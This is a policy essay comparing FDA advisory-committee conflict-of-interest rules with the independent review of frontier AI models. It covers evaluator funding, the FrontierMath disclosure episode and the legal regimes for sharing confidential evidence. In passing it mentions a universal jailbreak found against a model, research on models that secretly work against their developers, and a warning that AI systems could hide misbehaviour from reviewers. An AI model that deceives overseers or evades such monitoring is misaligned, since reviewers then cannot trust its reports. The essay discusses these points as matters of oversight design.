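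Neither study shows that the money caused the votes, since a company may invite a specialist onto its advisory board because the specialist already likes its approach. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative link under a broader one. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted votes better than conflicts did. Removing experts with ties may therefore change a committee's decisions partly by changing how much the committee knows.

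A small average effect can still matter in a close vote. In 2005, a committee considered the risks of three painkillers of the same type as Vioxx. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. Lurie and colleagues report these figures in the introduction to their study, which did not include this meeting.

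### When the agency disagrees

A committee's vote, biased or not, matters less when the FDA doesn't follow it. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from the committee's advice 22 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of these cases, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. The agency disagreed with the committee more often when the committee was divided, but the study found no link between these disagreements and members' conflicts of interest.

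RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that the committees considered safety actions, such as new warnings or the withdrawal of a product, at 27 of these meetings. The FDA departed from their advice 13 times, and in 12 of those cases it did less within a year than the committee wanted. So the agency was often slower to act than its advisers recommended, both in approving products and in restricting them.

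How often the FDA appears to follow a negative vote depends on the length of follow-up. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 drug meetings from 2010 to 2021. One year after a vote against a new drug, the FDA had not approved it in 58 of 66 cases. By November 2022, the agency had approved 20 of the 60 drugs whose negative vote was not reversed by a later committee. The median wait from a negative vote to approval was almost two years, long enough for new evidence to appear, but the agency seldom asked the committee to review that evidence.

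Overall, the FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of the votes. The committees may have persuaded the agency, or they may have predicted what it was already going to do. Daval and colleagues also mention that the FDA might organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that outside experts influence the agency.

### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. In 2019 Biogen stopped both of its main trials early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. In a later analysis of more data, patients on a high dose declined more slowly than patients on a placebo in one trial but not in the other.

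The FDA took the drug to its nervous system committee in November 2020. This time the agency and Biogen wrote the main briefing paper together, and it was largely favourable. The FDA attached a dissenting review by its statistical reviewer as an appendix. The committee therefore heard a dispute within the FDA instead of a clear challenge from the FDA to the sponsor. Even so, when asked whether the positive trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

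In June 2021, the agency approved aducanumab anyway through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The effect was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. According to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare Event*, officials had told the committee that they were not considering this route. They later told congressional investigators that they had used data from several drug programmes that were not available when the committee met.

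Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so its criticisms do not come from a neutral party, though its counts rest on public records. In 2024, Biogen announced that it was dropping the drug. The agency's reasoning about amyloid had some basis, since two other drugs that remove it modestly slowed decline in later trials. But if new data and a different legal test justified the approval, the FDA could have put both to the committee in a second meeting instead of deciding a question the committee had never considered.

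The case also shows that a financial or professional tie can be a poor guide to an expert's opinion. David Knopman, a neurologist on the committee and a prominent critic of the evidence, could not take part in the 2020 meeting because he had helped to run one of the aducanumab trials. The conflict rules are meant to stop a company's associates from helping it, but here they excluded a critic. His vote would not have changed the result, but the committee lost a member with first-hand knowledge of the trials.

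### Fewer meetings and hand-picked panels

Conflict rules have no effect if the FDA does not call a meeting. The agency held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. RAPS reported on a study of 482 new drugs, which found that 59 per cent of those approved in 2011 had gone to a committee first, compared with 6 per cent in 2021. Daval told AJMC (2024) that approvals against a committee's vote remained at about one a year. Open disagreement was therefore rare in 2021 partly because the FDA consulted committees less often. Meetings are expensive to prepare, and the agency may have been saving them for harder cases, but outsiders cannot easily tell which cases it considered hard.

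In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee votes on individual drugs because he did not think they were needed. The agency also began to use "expert panels", and held five in 2025. It describes them as round-table discussions among independent scientists who review the latest evidence and recommend regulatory action. FDA officials say the panels are not covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership. After a July 2025 panel on taking antidepressants during pregnancy, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists complained that the membership was badly unbalanced.

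The FDA partly reversed course in 2026. Kyle Diamantas, then the acting commissioner, decided to use advisory committees routinely again and to ask them about controversial decisions made under his predecessor, Marty Makary, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that a committee met in July to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma. On 30 September, FDA (2026) announced a nationwide effort to recruit committee members.

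This revival may not last, because if one commissioner can choose to restore the committees, the next can stop using them again. On 1 December, Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reported another change in the agency's leadership, and some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Donald Trump's term.

### Removing a whole committee

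In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not the FDA, on who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy argued that most members had received substantial funding from drug companies, including vaccine makers, and that officials had been lax in enforcing the conflict rules. He said he wanted to restore public trust. Makary had given a similar reason in April, when he announced that the FDA would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed.

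The available figures do not support removing all 17 members. PharmaVoice cites an analysis in *JAMA* that found the rate of conflicts on the vaccine committee fell from nearly 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Kennedy's statement covered funding members had received at any time, so it could be accurate even if few still had a conflict. But at a rate of 5 per cent, a rule aimed at current conflicts would have removed about one member.

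Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, several of them known critics of vaccine policy. Reuters reported that two had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. That work is also a financial interest, but one that could bias members against vaccine makers. In December 2025, the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every baby receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

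The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, arguing that the changes to the committee and to the vaccine schedule broke the law on how agencies make decisions. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported that a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the schedule changes in March 2026. A preliminary injunction holds while the case continues and does not settle it.

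Some critics had predicted this use of conflict rules. After the FDA promised to reduce conflicts on its own committees, one critic told Inside Health Policy (*In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts*) that the plan might be a "veiled pretext" for replacing the members with less accomplished people who shared Kennedy's views. That motive is hard to prove, but it is easier to check whether officials apply the same standard to reviewers whose advice they expect to like.

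In July 2026, the FDA asked its pharmacy compounding committee whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, which are unapproved drugs made of short chains of amino acids and popular with Kennedy's followers. Perrone (2026) had reported in June that the panel would include experts who promote the drugs. BioCentury counted seven panel members with ties to peptide businesses, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts.

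Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. The members with ties to peptide businesses may have had good reasons for their votes. But those ties did not keep them off the panel in 2026, even though past industry funding had been enough to justify removing an entire committee in 2025. Different agencies ran the two committees, but both answer to the same secretary.

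### How the same experts can give four results

Officials can influence a vote through conflict rules without making a false statement. Suppose six of a committee's 12 members have a financial tie. Of these six, four support a product and two oppose it. The six members without ties are evenly split. The official who decides on waivers has a fair idea of everyone's views.

| How the official uses waivers | Votes for | Votes against |
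|---|---|---|
| Waives every conflict | 7 | 5 |
| Waives no conflicts | 3 | 3 |
| Waives only the supporters' conflicts | 7 | 3 |
| Waives only the opponents' conflicts | 3 | 5 |

The official can defend each exclusion by pointing to a real tie, and each waiver by pointing to real expertise. The decisions in the last two rows look as proper as those in the first two when read one at a time. Outsiders can detect the bias only by comparing the members who received waivers with those who did not, and the FDA does not publish enough for them to do this reliably.

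Removing a whole committee gives an official even more control than granting waivers selectively, because the replacements can come from outside the original 12. A strict conflict-of-interest rule does not prevent this and may make it easier, since almost any experienced specialist has some past tie that could justify removal.

### Screening a panel for an AI review

A regulator that convenes experts to review an AI developer's capability finding would face the same problem, and AI evaluators' financial ties would make it worse. The regulator should write the screening rules before anyone nominates a member, and apply them equally to people expected to support the finding and people expected to oppose it. An ethics officer who has no part in the final decision should grant or refuse waivers. The regulator should publish every waiver and exclusion with a short reason, leaving out private financial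 details.

The rules should be strictest for people whose only ties are to the developer under review, because the FDA evidence of bias is strongest for that group. A specialist who has worked for several competing developers may be acceptable if the panel needs the expertise. Members should also agree not to take money from the developer for a fixed period after the review, perhaps two years. Some would lose significant income, so the regulator would have to pay them properly.

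Opinions need different treatment. Members should declare what they have said publicly about the model or its developer, but the regulator should use these declarations to balance the panel, not to exclude everyone who has a view. Otherwise a developer could disqualify its best-informed critics by pointing to what they have published.

When the panel votes, the regulator should publish the result both with and without the members who needed waivers, as Lurie and colleagues did for FDA votes. If the outcome is the same, those members' votes did not decide it, although their ties may still have influenced the discussion. If the outcome differs, the regulator should ask members without ties to re-examine the disputed point before relying on the majority.

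## Finding independent experts on frontier AI

Excluding experts with conflicts of interest works only if enough competent people remain. The FDA can usually do this, because thousands of cardiologists can assess a trial of a heart drug. Far fewer people can tell whether a developer elicited a model's abilities properly, and many of them work for developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, writes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. There are indeed few candidates at the end of 2026, though this view also gives the Forum's members a reason not to invite more outsiders.

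### Who could argue against a finding

| Organisation | Main field | Who pays for it | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | AI agents, automated AI research, loss of human control | Donors, plus a small European Union contract | Free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Models that secretly work against their developers | Investors, donors and customers | Charges for evaluations and offers a monitoring tool |
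| Transluce | Deception, manipulation and other model behaviour | Donors | OpenAI covers the computing costs of its current review |
| SecureBio | Biology | Mainly donors | Tests models for developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, weapons, safeguards | British taxpayers | Voluntary access agreements |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyberattacks, weapons, other security risks | American taxpayers | Voluntary access agreements |
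| University researchers | Almost any relevant science | Universities, public grants, companies | Grants, free credits, consulting, joint posts |

METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, so money is probably no longer its main constraint. The updates also list eight assessments of companies' models, monitoring systems or risk reports between March and early November 2026, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI.

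When METR reviewed an Anthropic report in 2026, it said that it lacked chemical, biological and cyber expertise. If a developer finds that its model is below the threshold for biological weapons, METR could challenge how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, but would need help to judge whether the test's laboratory problems were realistic. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is the only biology specialist in the table. It helped write a 2025 test of practical virology on which expert virologists averaged 22 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent.

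Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and had raised venture capital for a separate product arm. One of its three board seats belongs to a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. According to its *About Apollo*, Apollo ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025, so most developers have been its partners or customers.

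Transluce has a less obvious tie to developers. It says in its funding appeal on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, that developers have used its tools to align models such as Claude 4. It could therefore end up judging a model that its own tools helped align.

The UK AI Security Institute is much larger than any of these groups, with more than 100 technical staff by 2025. After six hours of expert work, its testers found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether OpenAI's final version fixed the problem. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers.

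The pool of outside testers has grown slowly. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and the security company Pattern Labs as its outside testers. Two of the four groups it invited to embed staff in November 2026 were already on that list.

### Why the supply is short

Pay is the most familiar reason that independent experts are hard to find. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier laboratories, and that the laboratories' soaring pay limits its recruitment. METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies. But a nonprofit cannot offer shares, which at a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary. Governments find it even harder to compete, because ordinary American civil-service salaries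 are capped at slightly under $200,000.

Many new AI researchers left universities for industry before they could become independent experts. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004.

The computing needed for thorough elicitation is expensive. Suppose a challenger gives a model 200 long tasks, with four attempts at each, at $25 per attempt. One round would cost $20,000, and trying ten combinations of tools and prompts would cost $200,000, which a university group would struggle to find for a single review. The obvious donor of computing time is the company under review, since it sells that time.

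Funding alone does not give reviewers the experience they need, though. Barnes explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards. People learn those details mainly by training frontier models, which only a few companies do, and these companies treat much of the method as a trade secret. Even repeating a developer's test is hard. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a proper replication may require a nearly identical model and every prompt and scoring rule. The person best able to challenge a developer's finding is therefore often someone who recently left that developer.

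Uncertain demand makes this worse. Until recently, developers alone decided whether to invite outsiders, so few people could plan a career as an evaluator. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. That should attract new firms, but a compliance auditor may not know how to elicit a model's full capabilities.

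### Six ties between reviewers and developers

Fees are the easiest tie to see. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market price but refuses any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a crude bribe but not the hope of another contract, which is a strong motive when only a handful of developers exist. An evaluator with five clients risks more by offending one of them than an accounting firm with 500 does.

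Free access is a milder version of the same problem. METR has taken no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model time for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. She also wrote that METR was open to donations from individual laboratory employees within limits, but it now refuses donations from employees of frontier companies.

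Employment can bias reviewers for or against a developer. Barnes used to work at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026. A former employee may protect old friends, or may have left in anger and judge the developer too harshly. A reviewer who hopes for a job at the developer has a clearer reason to be lenient.

Former employees may also still own shares. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from work on that developer. This is a sensible rule for individuals, but it doesn't cover a developer buying the evaluator itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a press report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the owners of any evaluator that might be sold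 have a reason to stay on good terms with likely buyers. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Evaluators and developers sometimes share backers. METR's supporters include donors who follow recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Nothing suggests that he has influenced a review, but a regulator choosing METR to review Anthropic should know about the connection.

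The remaining tie that can compromise an expert's independence is commitment to a view of AI risk. Experts who have spent years warning that AI could escape human control, or years dismissing the idea, have reputations to defend.

Voluntary disclosure probably misses many of these ties. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found that half the papers they examined in leading journals had ties to the industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of the ties went undisclosed. AI evaluators may be more open about their ties, but some of the same companies operate in both fields.

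### FrontierMath

The best-known conflict of interest in AI testing involved Epoch AI, a research group with a reputation for careful statistics. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with around 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the test until after this announcement.

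OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and answers. It had promised verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that promise. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

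The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The released model was a different version, and OpenAI may have used more computing time and a different selection of problems, so the gap does not show that the company cheated. But because OpenAI had held the answers, people who wondered about the gap could not rule out cheating.

Screening for opinions would not have caught this conflict. Epoch AI's *Our funding* states that the group does not lobby or advocate any particular stance on AI policy. A regulator should instead have asked who paid, what the contract kept secret and who had seen the answers. Withholding answers protects a test better than a promise does, and Epoch later arranged to keep OpenAI from seeing the solutions to a group of problems.

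### Too close, or too worried

People who think evaluators are too close to the laboratories can point to the terms of their work and to their personal ties. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, although it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, not for opinions. METR (2026) warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block some conclusions. Evaluators also know the companies' safety staff well and often trained in the same small groups, so a reviewer may be judging a friend's work.

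Others complain that the evaluators come from one intellectual community, which formed around the fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. This complaint also has some merit. METR aims to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and Apollo was founded with a focus on the danger of scheming models. Apollo's first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. A regulator that drew all its challengers from this community would risk repeating the mistake made in selecting Team B, because the challengers' shared assumptions would affect which dangers they tested for and how they interpreted an ambiguous score.

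Excluding every expert who worries about AI's dangers would be a mistake, since people who think a hazard is trivial seldom spend their careers measuring it. Worried experts have also published results that do not support their fears. In a trial that METR reported in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, which counted against predictions that AI would soon automate research.

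Both complaints can be true, and the two biases do not cancel out. Closeness makes a reviewer trust a company's staff, while fear of catastrophe makes the same reviewer quick to believe that a model is powerful. A report that the model may have crossed a threshold but the company is handling it well would fit both biases. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report came close to this conclusion. The review may well be correct, but a second reviewer from outside the community could give readers more reason to believe it.

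### Remedies and what they cost

The best evidence on stopping companies from choosing and paying their own auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally did both. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

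The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much random assignment alone contributed. Repeating a pollution reading is also much easier than repeating a judgement about biological weapons. Even so, a regulator could copy most of the design. Ten challenge teams at $5 million each would cost $50 million a year, which could be covered by a 0.1 per cent levy on the revenue of companies that together bring in $50 billion a year.

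One drawback of a levy is that companies that finance a fund soon want a say in how it works. Critics of the FDA have long made this complaint about the fees it collects from drug makers. Developers will also object that an assigned reviewer might be incompetent or leak secrets. They should be able to challenge a reviewer on stated grounds, and the body that assigns reviewers should decide the challenge. The European Union already appoints a scientific panel of independent experts on general-purpose AI, so public appointment is feasible. But assigning reviewers at random achieves little while only two organisations can do the work.

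Cooling-off periods reduce the supply further if officials draw them too broadly. OpenAI includes such periods, along with conflict disclosures, in its protocol for embedded assessments. Suppose 60 people could competently challenge a developer's elicitation, and 40 of them left a developer in the past two years, ten from each of four companies. Barring recent employees of any developer would leave 20 people, while barring only those from the developer under review would leave 50 and still exclude the people with the most direct conflict. The narrower rule is better for now, provided the remaining reviewers declare their other ties.

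Governments could hire more evaluators themselves at competitive salaries. *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of the system that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would like, describes 10 to 12 federal examiners working permanently inside a developer. Separate evaluators come from a national laboratory with special powers over hiring and pay. They test for the same danger at every company, so they would learn things that no single developer knows. Paying 12 evaluators $500,000 each would cost $6 million a year. That is a small sum for a government, but the salaries would be difficult to defend when colleagues earn far less, and companies can still hire the evaluators away. Public employees also answer to ministers, who may want their country's AI companies to win.

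Much of the work does not require experience with frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a biologist for biological risks and a cybersecurity specialist for cyber risks, alongside people who understand AI systems. Microbiologists can judge whether test problems are realistic, and statisticians can judge whether a trial was large enough. Only elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model, needs people skilled at doing this with frontier models. Dividing the work this way would let a regulator recruit from professions with thousands of members, though the recruits would need some weeks of training. The regulator should appoint at least two elicitation specialists so that the rest of the team does not have to rely on one person's opinion.

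AI models can also do part of the reviewing. A model can read thousands of test transcripts and mark the ones where another model refused, ran out of time or failed because it lacked a simple tool. Human reviewers can then check those cases. But the best reviewing models come from the developers under review or their rivals. A model may also share the blind spots of the one it examines, and METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. A regulator could use models from at least two companies, plant known errors in a sample of transcripts and count how many each model finds. If a model misses many of them, its finding no faults in the real transcripts is very weak evidence that there are none.

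## Giving reviewers confidential and hazardous evidence

Even a competent, independent reviewer cannot challenge a finding without seeing the evidence for it. Developers keep much of that evidence secret, often for good reasons. Courts, trade agencies and nuclear regulators have long handled similar material by letting a few named people read it and punishing anyone who misuses it. The right arrangement depends on the harm a leak would cause.

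### Three reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. They might use the information to attack the model or to build a weapon, and these dangers call for different precautions.

A trade secret, such as the method behind a training run, does harm if a competitor reads it, but a microbiologist with no ties to a competitor can read it safely. A review can protect such secrets by excluding competitors, preventing reviewers from using what they learn and punishing any who do. Because AI develops so quickly, many of these secrets lose their value within a year or two.

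Information about a model's security includes prompts that defeat its safeguards, blind spots in the system that monitors it, and anything that would help a thief copy its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Attackers seeking this information may break into a reviewer's computer instead of the developer's. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Reviewers should therefore read this material on machines the developer controls. Once the developer has fixed a weakness, it can often publish the details.

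Information that would help someone build a weapon, such as a correct answer to a test question about making a virus spread more easily, does not expire and nobody can patch it. Each reader needs vetting, and the public version of a report may have to leave the information out permanently.

A developer's stated reason for withholding information can fit more than one of these categories. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company said its redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason for anyone who thinks the industry is moving too fast. Either way, the remedy for trade secrets applies, because a reader with no connection to other developers can do little harm with the information.

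### Protective orders in courts and trade cases

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets an American judge limit how a party reveals a trade secret. The federal court for northern California, whose district includes Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order for patent and trade-secret cases. Under this order, the party handing over a document marks how secret it is. At the higher levels, the opponent's outside lawyers and experts may read the document, but most of the opponent's employees may not. The side hiring an expert must name the expert and disclose who has recently paid for their work, and the other side has seven days to object. The expert then signs an agreement to obey the order.

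Source code gets stricter treatment. The expert reads it in a locked room, often at the office of the owner's lawyers, on a computer with no internet connection. The owner may watch to prevent copying. The expert cannot take the code away on any device but can ask for paper copies of the limited portions needed for the case. Anyone who breaks the order risks fines, legal costs and punishment for contempt of court.

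These penalties deter people better than they repair damage. In 2012, a law firm defending Samsung failed to black out the terms of a licence between Apple and Nokia in an expert's report, then put the report where Samsung employees could read it. A judge later ordered the firm to pay about $2 million towards Apple's and Nokia's costs, but any employees who had read the terms still knew them. The protective order also weakens the review, since an expert who finds something odd in the code cannot ask the client's engineers about it. Lawyers also tend to mark too much as secret. The model order lets the other side challenge a marking, and the party that applied it must then justify it.

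American trade agencies use administrative protective orders to share companies' confidential data with outside reviewers. When a domestic manufacturer complains that foreign rivals are selling at unfairly low prices, the Commerce Department and the International Trade Commission collect cost and price data from both sides. Lawyers apply for access and swear to keep the data confidential. The commission also gives access to experts working under those lawyers, but not to anyone who helps a client make competitive decisions, such as setting prices. Approved readers can keep the data in their own offices if they lock it up, and must return or destroy it afterwards.

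Companies file a full version for these readers and a public version for everyone else. Under Commerce Department rules, the public version can generally summarise a secret number by giving a figure within 10 per cent of it. A reader who breaches the order can be reprimanded or barred from appearing before the commission for up to seven years, which could end the career of a lawyer who handles only trade cases. The main weakness is that the manufacturer cannot see a rival's cost figures, even though it may be the only one who would notice that a figure is implausible.

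A regulator could use either system to protect an AI developer's trade secrets. The threat of a ban would worry evaluators, who need access to do their work. But an official or a judge should decide whether a breach occurred, because a developer with that power could use it to exclude a critic.

### Nuclear security and classified evidence

American law calls the details of a nuclear plant's security, such as guard schedules and alarm layouts, "safeguards information". It is not classified, but section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission restrict it even when a private company holds it.

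Someone opposing a plant's licence must apply to the commission for access. Each reader has to pass a background check, which includes fingerprints and criminal records, and show a "need to know". In a licensing hearing, this means the reader needs the information to argue a specific objection and has the skills to use it. Approved readers sign a non-disclosure agreement, lock the papers in a secure container and work on a computer with no network connection. A breach can lead to a civil fine, or to criminal charges if it is wilful.

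Under the need-to-know rule, challengers must explain why they need a document before they know what is in it. They may also be denied a hearing. The commission refused a Californian citizens' group a closed hearing on sensitive evidence about possible terrorist attacks on the Diablo Canyon plant's spent-fuel store, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011. An AI regulator could make it easier for challengers to justify their requests by giving them an index of every test the developer ran, with the date, the type of record and the reason for withholding it. American courts often require a similar index when an agency withholds documents in a freedom-of-information case.

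The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs the use of secrets in criminal trials. Congress passed it partly because defendants who knew secrets could threaten to reveal them in court unless prosecutors dropped the case. The judge issues a protective order, and defence lawyers, who normally need a security clearance, read the documents in a secure facility. Prosecutors can ask the judge to let them replace a secret document with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts it would prove. The defence must give notice before using secret information at trial, and the judge can hold a closed hearing to decide what the jury may hear. A lawyer who leaks the information risks contempt proceedings and prosecution.

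At that stage the judge may accept a substitute only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the evidence stays secret, but the judge can dismiss the charge or decide the disputed point against the government.

The defence is at a disadvantage earlier on. A judge can hear from the prosecution alone before approving the removal of secrets from documents given to the defence, so the defence has no chance to explain why a small detail might matter. A cleared lawyer usually cannot discuss the secrets with a client who has no clearance.

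Security clearances would be of limited use for reviewing AI evidence. An American clearance requires a government sponsor and an investigation that can take months. With rare exceptions, only citizens qualify, which excludes many AI researchers. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a private company's biology test is not normally classified. The law on safeguards information is a better model for hazardous AI evidence, because it covers unclassified information in private hands and provides for vetting and penalties.

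### Britain's special advocates

Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found that a man facing deportation on national-security grounds had no adequate way to contest the secret case against him. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer appointed by a government law officer to represent the interests of a person excluded from part of a hearing. Parliament extended the system to civil claims more generally in 2013.

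The advocate can talk freely to the excluded person before seeing the secret evidence. The advocate then reads that evidence under security controls and attends the closed hearing, arguing that the government could safely disclose more and challenging whatever remains secret. An advocate who leaks the evidence can be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act.

After reading the evidence, the advocate cannot discuss the case with the excluded person without permission. If a secret report places the person at a meeting in Birmingham on a certain day, the advocate can't ask whether they were somewhere else, such as in hospital. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Lawyers call a summary that does this a gist. In 2011, 57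 of the advocates still told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair.

A challenge team reviewing an AI model would face the same difficulty if only one member could read the hazardous evidence. That member should collect the team's questions before reading it, and the team should receive a gist afterwards. The team has an advantage over a person facing deportation, because its uncleared members can still check how the developer ran the test.

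### What AI evaluators may see and publish

AI evaluators mostly work under contracts with the developer, without a judge or regulator to settle disputes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from such contracts. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and anything they discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published did not limit its grounds for refusing approval.

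The terms announced in late 2026 are more generous. Under Anthropic's October arrangement, six METR employees can publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI's November agreements give narrower access. Transluce says its pilot is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access at that level.

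| Evaluator and developer | Access | Limits on publication | What the evaluator may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions | In its October assessment, whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
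| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions |

The right to describe the limits, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency", is valuable because readers learn when a report has a gap, though not what the missing evidence would show. In METR's October assessment, some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

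Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI to publish something staff said, unless it can establish the point independently. This protects OpenAI from having a stray remark presented as fact. But an engineer's private doubt about a test may be the most useful thing an evaluator hears, and OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to attest to it, though Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined.

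If Transluce disputes a decision about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This is better than leaving every dispute to the staff under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. A regulator could hear the appeals instead.

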